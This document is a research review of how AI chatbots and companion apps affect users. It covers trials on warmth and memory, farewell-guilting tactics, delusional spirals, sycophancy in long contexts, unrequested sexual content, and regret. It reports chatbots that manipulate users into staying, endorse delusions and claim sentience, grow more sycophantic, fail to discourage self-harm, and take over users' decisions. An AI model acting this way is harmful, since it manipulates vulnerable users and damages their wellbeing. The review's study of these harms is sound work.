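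Psychosocial health, which covers mood, anxiety, loneliness and social connection, was no better after a month with a relationship-seeking version of the model than with a relationship-avoiding one. The estimates are precise enough to rule out all but very small effects in either direction. People who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health afterward than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They did no worse than people who had talked to the model only once, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that they missed a benefit rather than being directly harmed.

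Memory made surprisingly little difference. Participants noticed it, rating the model's recall of earlier conversations at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. They saw a model with memory as a little more like a friend, but they found it no more likeable or engaging, and it did not improve their psychosocial health. They also thought warm models without memory were more personalised than cold ones, so much of the feeling of being known may come from a friendly manner. This weakens the common assumption that chatbots are hard to stop using because they are personalised. But the trial tested only summaries of about 20 short conversations, not years of shared history or a model trained on users' reactions to keep them talking.

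Steering changed sycophancy as well as warmth. On the standard sycophancy tests the researchers ran, scores rose from 37% at a *λ* of −1.5 to 89% at a *λ* of 1.5, though the trial used a somewhat narrower range of *λ*. Participants who grew attached to the warmer versions may have been responding partly to flattery.

### What other trials add

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and let them use it for as long as they liked. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

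Few people used the extra freedom. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. A questionnaire measured problematic use, meaning excessive and compulsive use that harms the person. Scores averaged 1.2 after the first week, on a scale that starts at 1. Because hardly anyone used the chatbot heavily, the trial provides little evidence about people who use one for two hours every night.

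The best-known result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and socialised less by the end of the month. They also showed more emotional dependence on the chatbot and more problematic use. The researchers controlled for people's scores at the start, but they did not assign anyone to heavy use, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the longer chats.

The randomised comparisons are less alarming. People used the engaging voice longest, at 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, yet they scored slightly lower on dependence and problematic use than text users who spent the same amount of time. This comparison is imperfect because the voice itself lengthened the chats, and longer chats were associated with more dependence. The trial also found less dependence with personal conversations than with a free choice of topic, whereas Kirk and colleagues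 found that emotional conversations increased reliance on the AI compared with political ones. These findings may not conflict, because people who can choose may bring the chatbot the problems they most want help with.

Neither trial had a group that used no AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 306 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

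In the group asked to give up AI for two weeks, 214 of the 263 people who finished the study never broke the rule. That is 81% of the finishers and 70% of everyone assigned. The researchers paid them an extra $80 for complying. Participants had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people least able to stop may never have joined. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of participants, so the result is better evidence about productivity use than about nightly conversations with a character.

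Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with one day without it, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the break ended. The effect was small, and the researchers found none on mood or general wellbeing. Participants also spent time with more people in person, and some described asking relatives or colleagues for things they would normally ask ChatGPT for, such as recipes. At the follow-up, the two groups did not differ significantly in problematic use. Those who had stopped for two weeks said they now used ChatGPT less, but the usage records that some of them shared showed no significant difference.

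*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks after the study ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

### When the user says goodbye

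A company can also try to keep users as they are leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it. Farewells appeared in 12% to 23% of the conversations in three collections. In two of those collections, more than half of the longest conversations included one. The app can treat a farewell as a sign that the user is about to leave.

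To see how apps respond to a goodbye, the researchers had a language model play the user in 1,200 conversations with six companion apps. The model said goodbye after four exchanges, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies pressed the user to stay, for instance by complaining that it was too soon or by offering to show a selfie. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.AI and 14% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, gave no such replies in 200 conversations.

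The audit can't show whether anyone designed these replies. A character playing a jealous lover may cling because jealous lovers do so in the fiction the model learned from. Training for engagement doesn't fully explain the replies, since Chai had published its method of rewarding replies that prolong a conversation, yet had the lowest rate of the five.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with one of six messages, and participants could leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

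| Jessie's reply | Average time stayed | Further messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Says a polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer first | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

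Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the polite one did. Curiosity explained why the hint worked so well. Anger explained some of the extra messages, because people told Jessie off, but not the extra time. Guilt did not explain either increase, even after the plea, and neither did enjoyment. So people stayed longer without enjoying it more. Similarly, people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues wanted more of a chatbot they had come to like less.

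The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and 43% of participants answered politely, as they might answer a person. Much of the extra engagement therefore came from people trying to leave without being rude, but an app that counts messages would record it as interest.

The most effective reply added only 82 seconds. That would come to about eight hours over a year if it worked every night, but a hint that never leads anywhere would presumably soon stop working. However, participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt usually needs an established relationship. The same plea might work better on the woman with the companion app, who has talked to her character every night for a year. The tactics also carry a risk for the company. In a final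 experiment, they made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app, especially when the language was coercive or needy.

### Relief from loneliness

Many users return because the conversations help them. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, which found that AI companions can relieve loneliness and that feeling heard explains much of the effect. In one part of that research, about 300 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Fang and colleagues cite other work in which chatbots reduced loneliness and helped prevent suicide. In the 2025 survey of Character.AI users, many people credited their chatbots with emotional support, less loneliness and better moods, though others mentioned excessive use and withdrawal from people.

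These findings are compatible with the trials that found no lasting benefit. Kirk and colleagues also found that people felt better immediately after talking to a relationship-seeking version than to a relationship-avoiding one, but the difference was only 2.5 points on a 100-point scale and shrank over the month. A conversation may well relieve loneliness for an evening without making the person less lonely a month later, and that temporary relief can still be a good reason to have it.

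The average effect could also be zero because the chatbot helped some people and harmed others. Kirk and colleagues recruited a cross-section of British adults, most of whom had not been looking for companionship from AI. A widower with nobody to talk to might gain more than the average participant, but he might also find it harder to stop using it. The survey of Character.AI users gives little support to the idea that lonely people gain more. People with few close friends were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, but doing so did not appear to offset the lower wellbeing that goes with having few friends.

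### Is "addiction" the right word?

According to Shen and colleagues, critics of the term say there is too little evidence that chatbots impair people's lives. Namvarpour and colleagues mention a related objection, that questionnaires for technology addiction borrow from research on drugs and can mistake enthusiasm for illness. Someone who has just fallen in love thinks about one person all day, feels better in that person's company and suffers when they are apart. That person would meet three of Griffiths's six components of addiction, and a novelist close to finishing a book might meet four. On this view, heavy use is a disorder only when it causes distress or stops a person from functioning.

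The criteria for gaming disorder offer a stricter test of compulsive use. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases recognises the disorder when people lose control over their gaming, put it ahead of other activities and continue despite the damage, typically for 12 months. Some Reddit posts describe all three signs in people's use of these systems, but a single post seldom establishes the duration. The trials could not establish whether participants met the criteria, since the longest period of use was four weeks and nobody diagnosed the participants.

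Kirk and colleagues see another difference from drugs. Larger doses of an addictive drug usually produce more dependence, but the warmest version of their chatbot put people off. They think the main risk may be better described as displacement, where time with the AI crowds out sleep, exercise or friends. Zhao and colleagues' results fit that account, because people who gave up AI spent more time with other people, even though most had used it for practical tasks. Displacement can happen without a loss of control, so it could affect far more people than addiction does, but each of them less severely.

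Shen and colleagues reply that refusing to recognise a real problem also hurts people. In their data, what seemed to help depended on the type of use. People absorbed in roleplay, for example, may do better if they replace it with another activity. Such advice is hard to develop for an unrecognised condition.

Calling themselves addicted might also weaken people's self-control, if they conclude that trying to stop is pointless. None of the chatbot studies tests this. Kirk and colleagues cite a survey in which half of Americans called themselves addicted to their phones, so many people evidently use the word for a habit they can live with. Teenagers on the Character.AI forum used it too, often in posts asking strangers for advice on quitting. They were still trying to stop, though thinking of themselves as addicted may have made them less confident of succeeding.

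## Does the content become more extreme over time?

Escalation is a change over time towards more intense, extreme or narrow content, and it can happen even if someone spends the same hour a night with an app for months. Suppose the woman with the companion app began with stories about a house by the sea, and six months later her stories are about a lover who locks her inside it. She may have wanted darker stories and asked for them, or the app may have introduced the captivity unprompted. Or the app may have added one dark detail, which she liked enough to request more, and then built on her request.

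A simple model separates these possibilities. Score each story's intensity from 0 to 10, and let *u* be the intensity she asks for. The app delivers *u* + *b*, where *b* is how far it overshoots. Her next request moves a fraction *a* of the way towards what she received, and her own changing tastes add *c*:

next request = *u* + *ab* + *c*

If only *c* is positive, she would have asked any app for stronger stories. If only *b* is positive, the app keeps writing stories stronger than she asked for, but her requests don't change. Her requests and the app's stories reinforce each other only when both *a* and *b* are positive. With *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.2 and *c* = 0, her requests rise by 0.1 points a night, or 3 points in 30 nights, although no story is more than 0.2 points stronger than she asked for.

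Researchers can't tell which of these happened from a list of the stories she read. A full log would let them see who introduced each theme, but not why she welcomed it. As Li and colleagues point out, repeated choices may reflect an existing preference, the influence of earlier exposure, or both. Researchers can measure *b* by sending the same messages to different systems. They would have to measure *a* by randomly assigning people to systems that overshoot by different amounts and then tracking what those people request. Measuring *c* requires a comparison group that uses no such system.

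### Logs of delusional conversations

The most detailed records come from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, mainly GPT-4o. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from their conversations in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Some of these people believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel, and others that their chatbot was conscious. A language model labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking, and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as containing claims or hints of sentience. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Such messages also predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long, although romance may be a result of heavy use as well as a cause.

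In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used almost the same logs to test for a feedback loop. In their statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion raises the odds that later messages will too, and this influence fades with every turn. The model estimates how strongly the user and the chatbot each influence the other's later messages and their own.

| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until it halves | Average over the logs |
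|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Strengths and averages are in log-odds, a scale on which influences add up. With no earlier delusional messages, a typical chatbot in the model would endorse a delusion in about 7% of its messages. An accumulated influence of 2 raises that to 36%. In about a quarter of the chatbots' replies, the influence of their own earlier messages was greater than 2. Users had the strongest immediate effect, but once a chatbot had agreed that it was conscious, it tended to keep saying so.

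The model fitted much worse without the chatbot's influence on the user, which supports the idea of a loop. But a worsening illness or several sleepless nights could affect both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, and the model can't rule that out. The labels also record only whether a message endorsed a delusion, so they can show delusions persisting and spreading but not becoming more extreme. Everyone in the sample had come to harm, so the logs can't be used to estimate how often similar conversations end without harm. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), which asks whether "AI psychosis" should be a distinct diagnosis, treats a causal link as unproven.

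Deliberately reinforcing people's delusions would be unethical, so researchers experiment on simulated users. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) had a language model imitate Reddit users and talk to three chatbots for 34 turns. One group imitated people who had posted at least 100 times in forums on subjects such as paranoia and hallucinations. The other imitated people from forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering. Delusion-related language increased steadily in the first group and stayed level or declined in the second. The increase was much smaller when the chatbot's replies took the user's current delusion score into account. But a language model working from five old posts may increasingly exaggerate a person's style, and a real person might log off or ring a friend.

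### Do chatbots become more agreeable in long conversations?

A conversation's length alone seems to matter less than its content. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without those histories. A memory profile summarising the user increased overly agreeable replies by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile had no significant effect on Llama 4 Scout, but the full conversation increased that model's overly agreeable replies by 25%, and a synthetic conversation with no real user increased them by 15%. Neither the profile nor the conversation had a significant effect on GPT-5.1.

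In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, under several conditions. They counted agreement only when the user's claim called for a challenge, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault.

| What the model read before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
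| A one-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long personal conversation | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long conversation on maths, science and coding | +2.42 |
| A long personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| The long technical conversation alone | −1.45 |

The long conversations reached 32,000 tokens (word fragments). Technical conversations made the models slightly less agreeable, while personal ones made them more agreeable, even when the conversation came from a different invented user. The effect of the profile ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Both experiments compare single replies, so they show that personal context makes many models more compliant, but not that compliance keeps rising over months.

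Evidence from real delusional conversations is less reassuring about the effect of length. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 excerpts from 18 users' chats to newer models and scored each model's next reply. Every additional 100 earlier messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the rate of replies that claimed a relationship with the user by about 6. Sycophancy did not change detectably. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

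Newer models did better on the whole, but unevenly. GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies 15.6% of the time, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o and 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary chats, because the researchers picked excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. The tested models were also continuing conversations in which another chatbot had written the earlier replies, and might never have reached that point on their own.

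For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages in late 2025, one a day, from an invented man who starts out stressed and short of sleep and gradually becomes psychotic. He gets worse whatever the model replies, so the experiment tests whether a model detects escalation, not whether it causes it. Three Claude 4.5 models identified a mental health problem within six days. Six other models took at least 21 days, and four, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never did. As the man deteriorated, those four models' replies offered more emotional support and psychological interpretation without suggesting that he might be ill.

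Two versions of GPT-5.1 recognised the problem, on days 7 and 14, but never advised him to stop talking to the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 advised this from day 3, which the researchers consider premature. Each model had only one conversation, so the exact days may be partly due to chance. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) also compared models, testing them at the first message, after 50 turns and after 116 turns of a conversation about living in a simulation. 404 Media reported that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini showed the highest risk.

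### Sexual and violent content that users did not request

In the delusion logs, both sides usually contributed to the escalation, but some companion users describe a more one-sided pattern. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users in November 2025. The most pervasive harm these users reported having already suffered was unrequested sexual, violent or otherwise distressing content. One participant used a companion on the app Nomi.AI to work through emotions, and after a couple of weeks the character developed a sexual fetish. The participant tried the company's support service and fixes from Reddit, then deleted the character. Another participant had lasting nightmares after companions brought up sexual violence mid-conversation.

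Another participant said that a service might refuse a request four times and comply on the fifth, and that it seemed to refuse less afterwards. Here the user keeps asking for stronger material until the system produces it, which is a different problem from a character introducing it unprompted.

The participants came from Reddit groups for companion users, so the interviews can't show how common either experience is. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) searched 35,105 negative reviews of Replika, written between 2017 and 2023, and found 800 that complained of unwanted sexual behaviour. These are 2.3% of the reviews searched, but negative reviews can't show how common the behaviour is among users either. In 177 of the complaints, the behaviour persisted, often after the user had objected, and 106 mentioned unwanted requests for photos or unwanted images.

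About a tenth of the complaints concerned misbehaviour early on. When a character flirts in the first conversation, its default settings or training are a likelier cause than escalation in response to the user. Another 93 reviews described seductive marketing, which suggests a commercial motive in some cases. Companies may dispute who started the behaviour. One participant interviewed by Eom and colleagues said that a lead developer told people who complained that they must have said something to prompt it. A complete transcript could often show who started it, but reviews and interviews rarely include one.

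### Do video recommendations lead people to extremes?

Researchers have studied escalation on YouTube for longer, and their results depend heavily on whether they study what users do or what the algorithm recommends. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2020) traced 72 million comments and found that many people who commented on far-right videos had earlier commented on milder ones. This is escalation in what people watched, but the comments don't show what caused it.

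*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) followed the browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. It found no sign that recommendations systematically drove people to far-right videos, which viewers often reached from elsewhere on the web. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) tracked 1,181 Americans in 2020. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already held strongly resentful views about race or gender, and YouTube rarely recommended these channels to people who didn't subscribe to them. However, YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019, so the result may not apply to earlier years.

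*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) reports some contrary evidence from 100,000 automated accounts. As the accounts followed recommendations, the share of recommended videos from conspiracy and other problematic channels grew, especially for accounts trained on very right-wing videos. That share never exceeded 2.5%, but more than a third of the accounts encountered at least one such video.

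The cleanest test separates the effect of users' choices from that of the algorithm. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave bots the viewing histories of real people. Some bots kept copying what the person watched, while others only followed recommendations. The second group's viewing was less partisan on average, and the difference was largest for heavy partisan viewers. On this evidence, people's own choices explain more of the escalation on YouTube than its algorithm does. The study is about politics, though, and a system that steers viewers towards moderate news might still steer them towards more intense violence or sex.

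### Tolerance in pornography use

Pornography is the older medium most like a private generator, because people usually watch it alone and can always find more. Tolerance here would mean needing stronger material, not just more of it. Some viewers report something like this. *Online sexual activities* (2016) is a survey of 434 men by Wéry and Billieux, in which 49% said they had at least sometimes sought out sexual content or activities that they had previously found uninteresting or disgusting. But a new interest isn't necessarily a more extreme one, and a single survey can't show whether earlier viewing caused the change.

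Following the same people over time gives a different answer. In *Testing the content progression thesis*, Landripet, Buško and Štulhofer (2019) surveyed Croatian teenage boys repeatedly. Boys who used pornography more often did not develop a stronger preference for violent or coercive material. Shor and Seida's *Harder and Harder* (2019) examined 269 popular Pornhub videos and found no steady rise in aggression over about a decade. Viewers also tended to prefer the less aggressive videos. Escalation therefore doesn't seem to be typical, but averages could easily hide a small group of people who do move to more extreme material.

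### What generation could change

Much of this reassuring evidence comes from media with a fixed catalogue. Suppose a site has 10 million videos and only one in 100,000 is extreme enough for a particular viewer. That leaves 100 videos, and at five a day he will have seen them all in 20 days. He can then repeat them, wait for new ones, lose interest or settle for something milder. A generator can make him a 101st video that is slightly more extreme and closer to his tastes than the last. In the simple model, replacing the catalogue with a generator may therefore remove the limit on what the system can deliver.

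This is an inference, and no experiment has tested it. Li and colleagues also only hypothesise that generation, memory and the ability to infer what a user means tighten the feedback loop. Safety training makes many models refuse extreme requests, although a downloaded model may have had that training removed. Generators could even slow escalation, because they can deliver exactly what the user asked for, whereas a recommender that lacks the right video may suggest a more extreme one. People may also leave when they get bored. In the four-week British trial, ratings of the warmest chatbots declined as the novelty wore off.

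None of these studies followed the content of a personalised generative feed over months. The delusion logs come closest, but they cover only people who came to harm. Karnam and colleagues collected ChatGPT histories covering up to three years of more ordinary use, but did not measure whether the conversations became more extreme.

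## Do users regret their use?

A woman who stays up late using a companion app might wake up tired and wish she had stopped at eleven, or she might think the evening was worth it. If she regrets it, that is evidence of harm by her own standards, whatever an outsider thinks of companion apps. A thumbs-up that night can't show whether she will regret it, because she doesn't yet know how she will feel in the morning.

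### Approval and regret among Claude's users

The closest evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They used Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising chats, to look for three kinds of distortion.

A conversation can distort a user's beliefs, for example when Claude confirms her suspicion that her colleagues are plotting against her. It can distort value judgements when Claude decides for the user what is right or what matters, perhaps by declaring a boyfriend toxic and telling the user to leave him. It can distort actions when the user lets Claude make a personal decision and then acts on it, for example by sending a break-up message that Claude wrote.

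Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion, because a transcript rarely reveals what someone values. A user who sends Claude's break-up message may have wanted to leave for years and just struggled to find the words. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 conversations | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
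| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Potential distortion of actions is the most common kind at the moderate level and the least common at the severe level. Many people ask Claude to make a few significant decisions for them, but very few hand over decisions across their whole lives. Rates also vary widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

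The rates of severe cases are rough estimates. A language model graded the conversations, and its grades fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. But that is a loose test on a scale with only four levels, including "none", and when severe cases are rare, a few errors can distort their rate. If the model wrongly graded one harmless conversation in 2,600 as severe for beliefs, those mistakes would account for half of the cases it graded that way.

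Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it isn't simply the result of people rating coding help more harshly than relationship advice.

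Approval was well below average where users appeared to have acted on distorted value judgements or plans. In one group of about 50 conversations, people had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many said that they regretted it immediately, or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Some recipients had rejected or blocked them.

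The method partly causes those low ratings, because the researchers counted expressions of regret as one sign that distortion had occurred. Suppose 1,000 people send messages that Claude wrote, and 100 of them come back to say they regret it. If 20% of the regretful users and 80% of the other 900 give a thumbs-up, overall approval is 74%. If the software detects all 100 regretful users and only 100 of the contented ones, approval among the detected cases is 50%. The ratings therefore confirm that some people regretted what they did, but not that most people who follow Claude's advice end up unhappy with it.

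People who had adopted false beliefs were an exception and gave more thumbs-up than average. In another group of about 50 conversations, users had come to believe in things like coordinated surveillance or the hidden feelings of someone they were attracted to. Some cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret, although the consequences included lost money and damaged relationships.

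About 720 of the December conversations (0.048%) showed signs that users had adopted false beliefs, and about 270 (0.018%) showed signs of distorted actions. The researchers found no acted-on value judgements in that sample, only among the rated conversations. They regard these figures as likely lower bounds, because they count only cases where the user returned to the same conversation and said what happened. A woman who sends a friend a message Claude wrote in March may not understand until June why the friend stopped calling. If she then mentions it in a new chat, or to nobody, the original conversation will contain no sign of her regret.

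Ratings from single conversations also don't show how the same woman would have rated a reply that asked what she wanted to say to her friend. They don't show whether approval was a mistake either, since some people may sincerely want someone else to decide. Few users rate anything, and Anthropic notes that those who do are more likely to rate conversations that were unusually good or bad.

Training might correct for users' short-term approval, so Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts which reply people will prefer. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude wrote 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit replies that take over the user's judgement, and the preference model chose the best from larger and larger groups of them. The share of chosen replies that took over the user's judgement barely changed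 as the groups grew. The preference model didn't strongly favour such replies, as raw user ratings might have done, but it didn't filter them out either.

Companion apps could produce more of these cases than Claude does. Severe emotional attachment appeared in only about 1 in 1,200 Claude conversations, and distortion was more common where attachment was stronger. Attachment was also one of the factors most closely associated with signs that users had acted on the distortion. These are correlations, though, and many companion users write fiction with a character rather than ask it how to reply to an ex-boyfriend.

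### Evidence from social media

Researchers have studied unwanted use of social media for longer, and some of their experiments gave participants a financial stake in their answers. In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, described in *Digital addiction* (2026). An app on participants' Android phones recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, more than half felt they used their phones too much, while about 42% wanted no change.

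One group could set daily time limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and participants usually couldn't override them immediately. Limits were optional, but 89% of the group set them, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. Another group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, and six weeks after the payments ended they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming.

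Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimate that, without self-control problems, participants would have used the apps 48 minutes a day (31%) less. They estimate that these problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

Setting a limit isn't the same as feeling regret, but in one respect it is better evidence, because people chose their limits in advance and couldn't be reacting to an evening that happened to turn out badly. The original paper, *Digital Addiction* (2021), found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems, so they may also have set their limits too loosely.

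People can overuse a product and still be better off with it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year in total, while estimates of the benefit from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. Paying people to cut down raised their wellbeing by only 0.09 standard deviations, and the limits had no statistically significant effect on it.

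Self-control problems don't require an audience, so this result should apply to private media better than most results do. The woman who means to stop at eleven and stops at half past twelve has the same problem as someone who scrolls past a planned bedtime. But the 31% figure doesn't apply, because it comes from volunteers whom researchers had guided through setting limits, on apps that mix scrolling with messages from friends. Researchers could run a similar experiment in which companion users can lock the character at a time they choose, then measure how many do so and how much they would pay to keep the lock.

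*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports a mid-2023 study in which researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students knew that their answers could determine whether they received a real offer. The average price that current users set depended on who else would quit.

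| Who gives up the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Student needs $55 | Student needs $47 |
| The student, when other participants on campus have also received an offer | Student needs $39 | Student needs $37 |
| All participants on campus, including the student | Student would pay $24 | Student would pay $6 |

By this measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have been better off if the platform had disappeared from their campus. Bursztyn and colleagues explain how people can wish a product away and still use it. Let *u*(1, *X*) be the value to a student of using the platform when a fraction *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) the value of staying off it. If nobody uses it, the value is zero. Then:

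price of quitting alone = *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*)

value of the platform's existence = *u*(1, *X*)

For the average TikTok user, the first quantity is $55 and the second is −$24, so *u*(0, *X*) is −$79. TikTok makes this student $24 worse off, but being without it while everyone else stays on it would be much worse. These figures are approximate because the offer covered only students who took part, not the whole campus.

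Private media may lack this trap, because nobody misses out on a story written for somebody else. If people who stay off companion apps are no worse off however many others use them, *u*(0, *X*) is zero and the two measures are identical. A woman who would need to be paid $20 to give up her companion would then also be $20 better off, by her own valuation, because it exists. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by Bursztyn and colleagues, reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason people gave for using a platform they wished did not exist. It was the main reason for 40% of the TikTok users and 76% of the Instagram users who felt this way.

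Some of these reasons, however, also apply to media that only the user sees. According to a chart from The Hamilton Project (2026), which published the brief, about a third of the TikTok users who wished it did not exist mentioned addiction. Private media could also trap users indirectly. If a student's friends spend their evenings with AI companions, she has fewer people to go out with, even though she never sees what the companions write. As more people used companions, her evenings without one would become lonelier. No experiment has measured this effect.

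The estimated size of the trap also depends on how researchers ask about it. When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with the 60% implied by their prices. For Instagram, the direct question gave the higher figure, 57% against the 46% implied by prices. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually keen to quit. However, just 5% of the students wanted a world without phone maps, which suggests they weren't simply hostile to apps.

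A feed can also hold people's attention without giving them what they say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted more like each one.

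Twitter users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those in the chronological feed, and its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Longer use was therefore a poor guide to how much people valued what they saw, especially when it came to political tweets.

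Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted, keeping the ten tweets that each person rated highest. This feed was less angry and partisan, but mainly because it had fewer posts from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as before. A chatbot that followed its user's stated wishes might be similarly one-sided, readily criticising the user's sister but never the user.

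This gap between engagement and stated wishes could easily occur in private media, since lingering over a post is also private. Its size on Twitter probably depended on political quarrels between strangers, which a personalised bedtime story wouldn't contain. Participants also rated each tweet right after reading it, so the ratings measure what they wanted at that moment, not what they regretted later.

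Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked users directly about regret in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* For a week in the summer of 2024, 17 Android users in the United States let a study app sample their phone use. The study app asked why they were opening each app, then took a screenshot every five seconds. At eight each evening, it invited them to review the screenshots and rate on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that they regretted each session. They rated 3,946 sessions.

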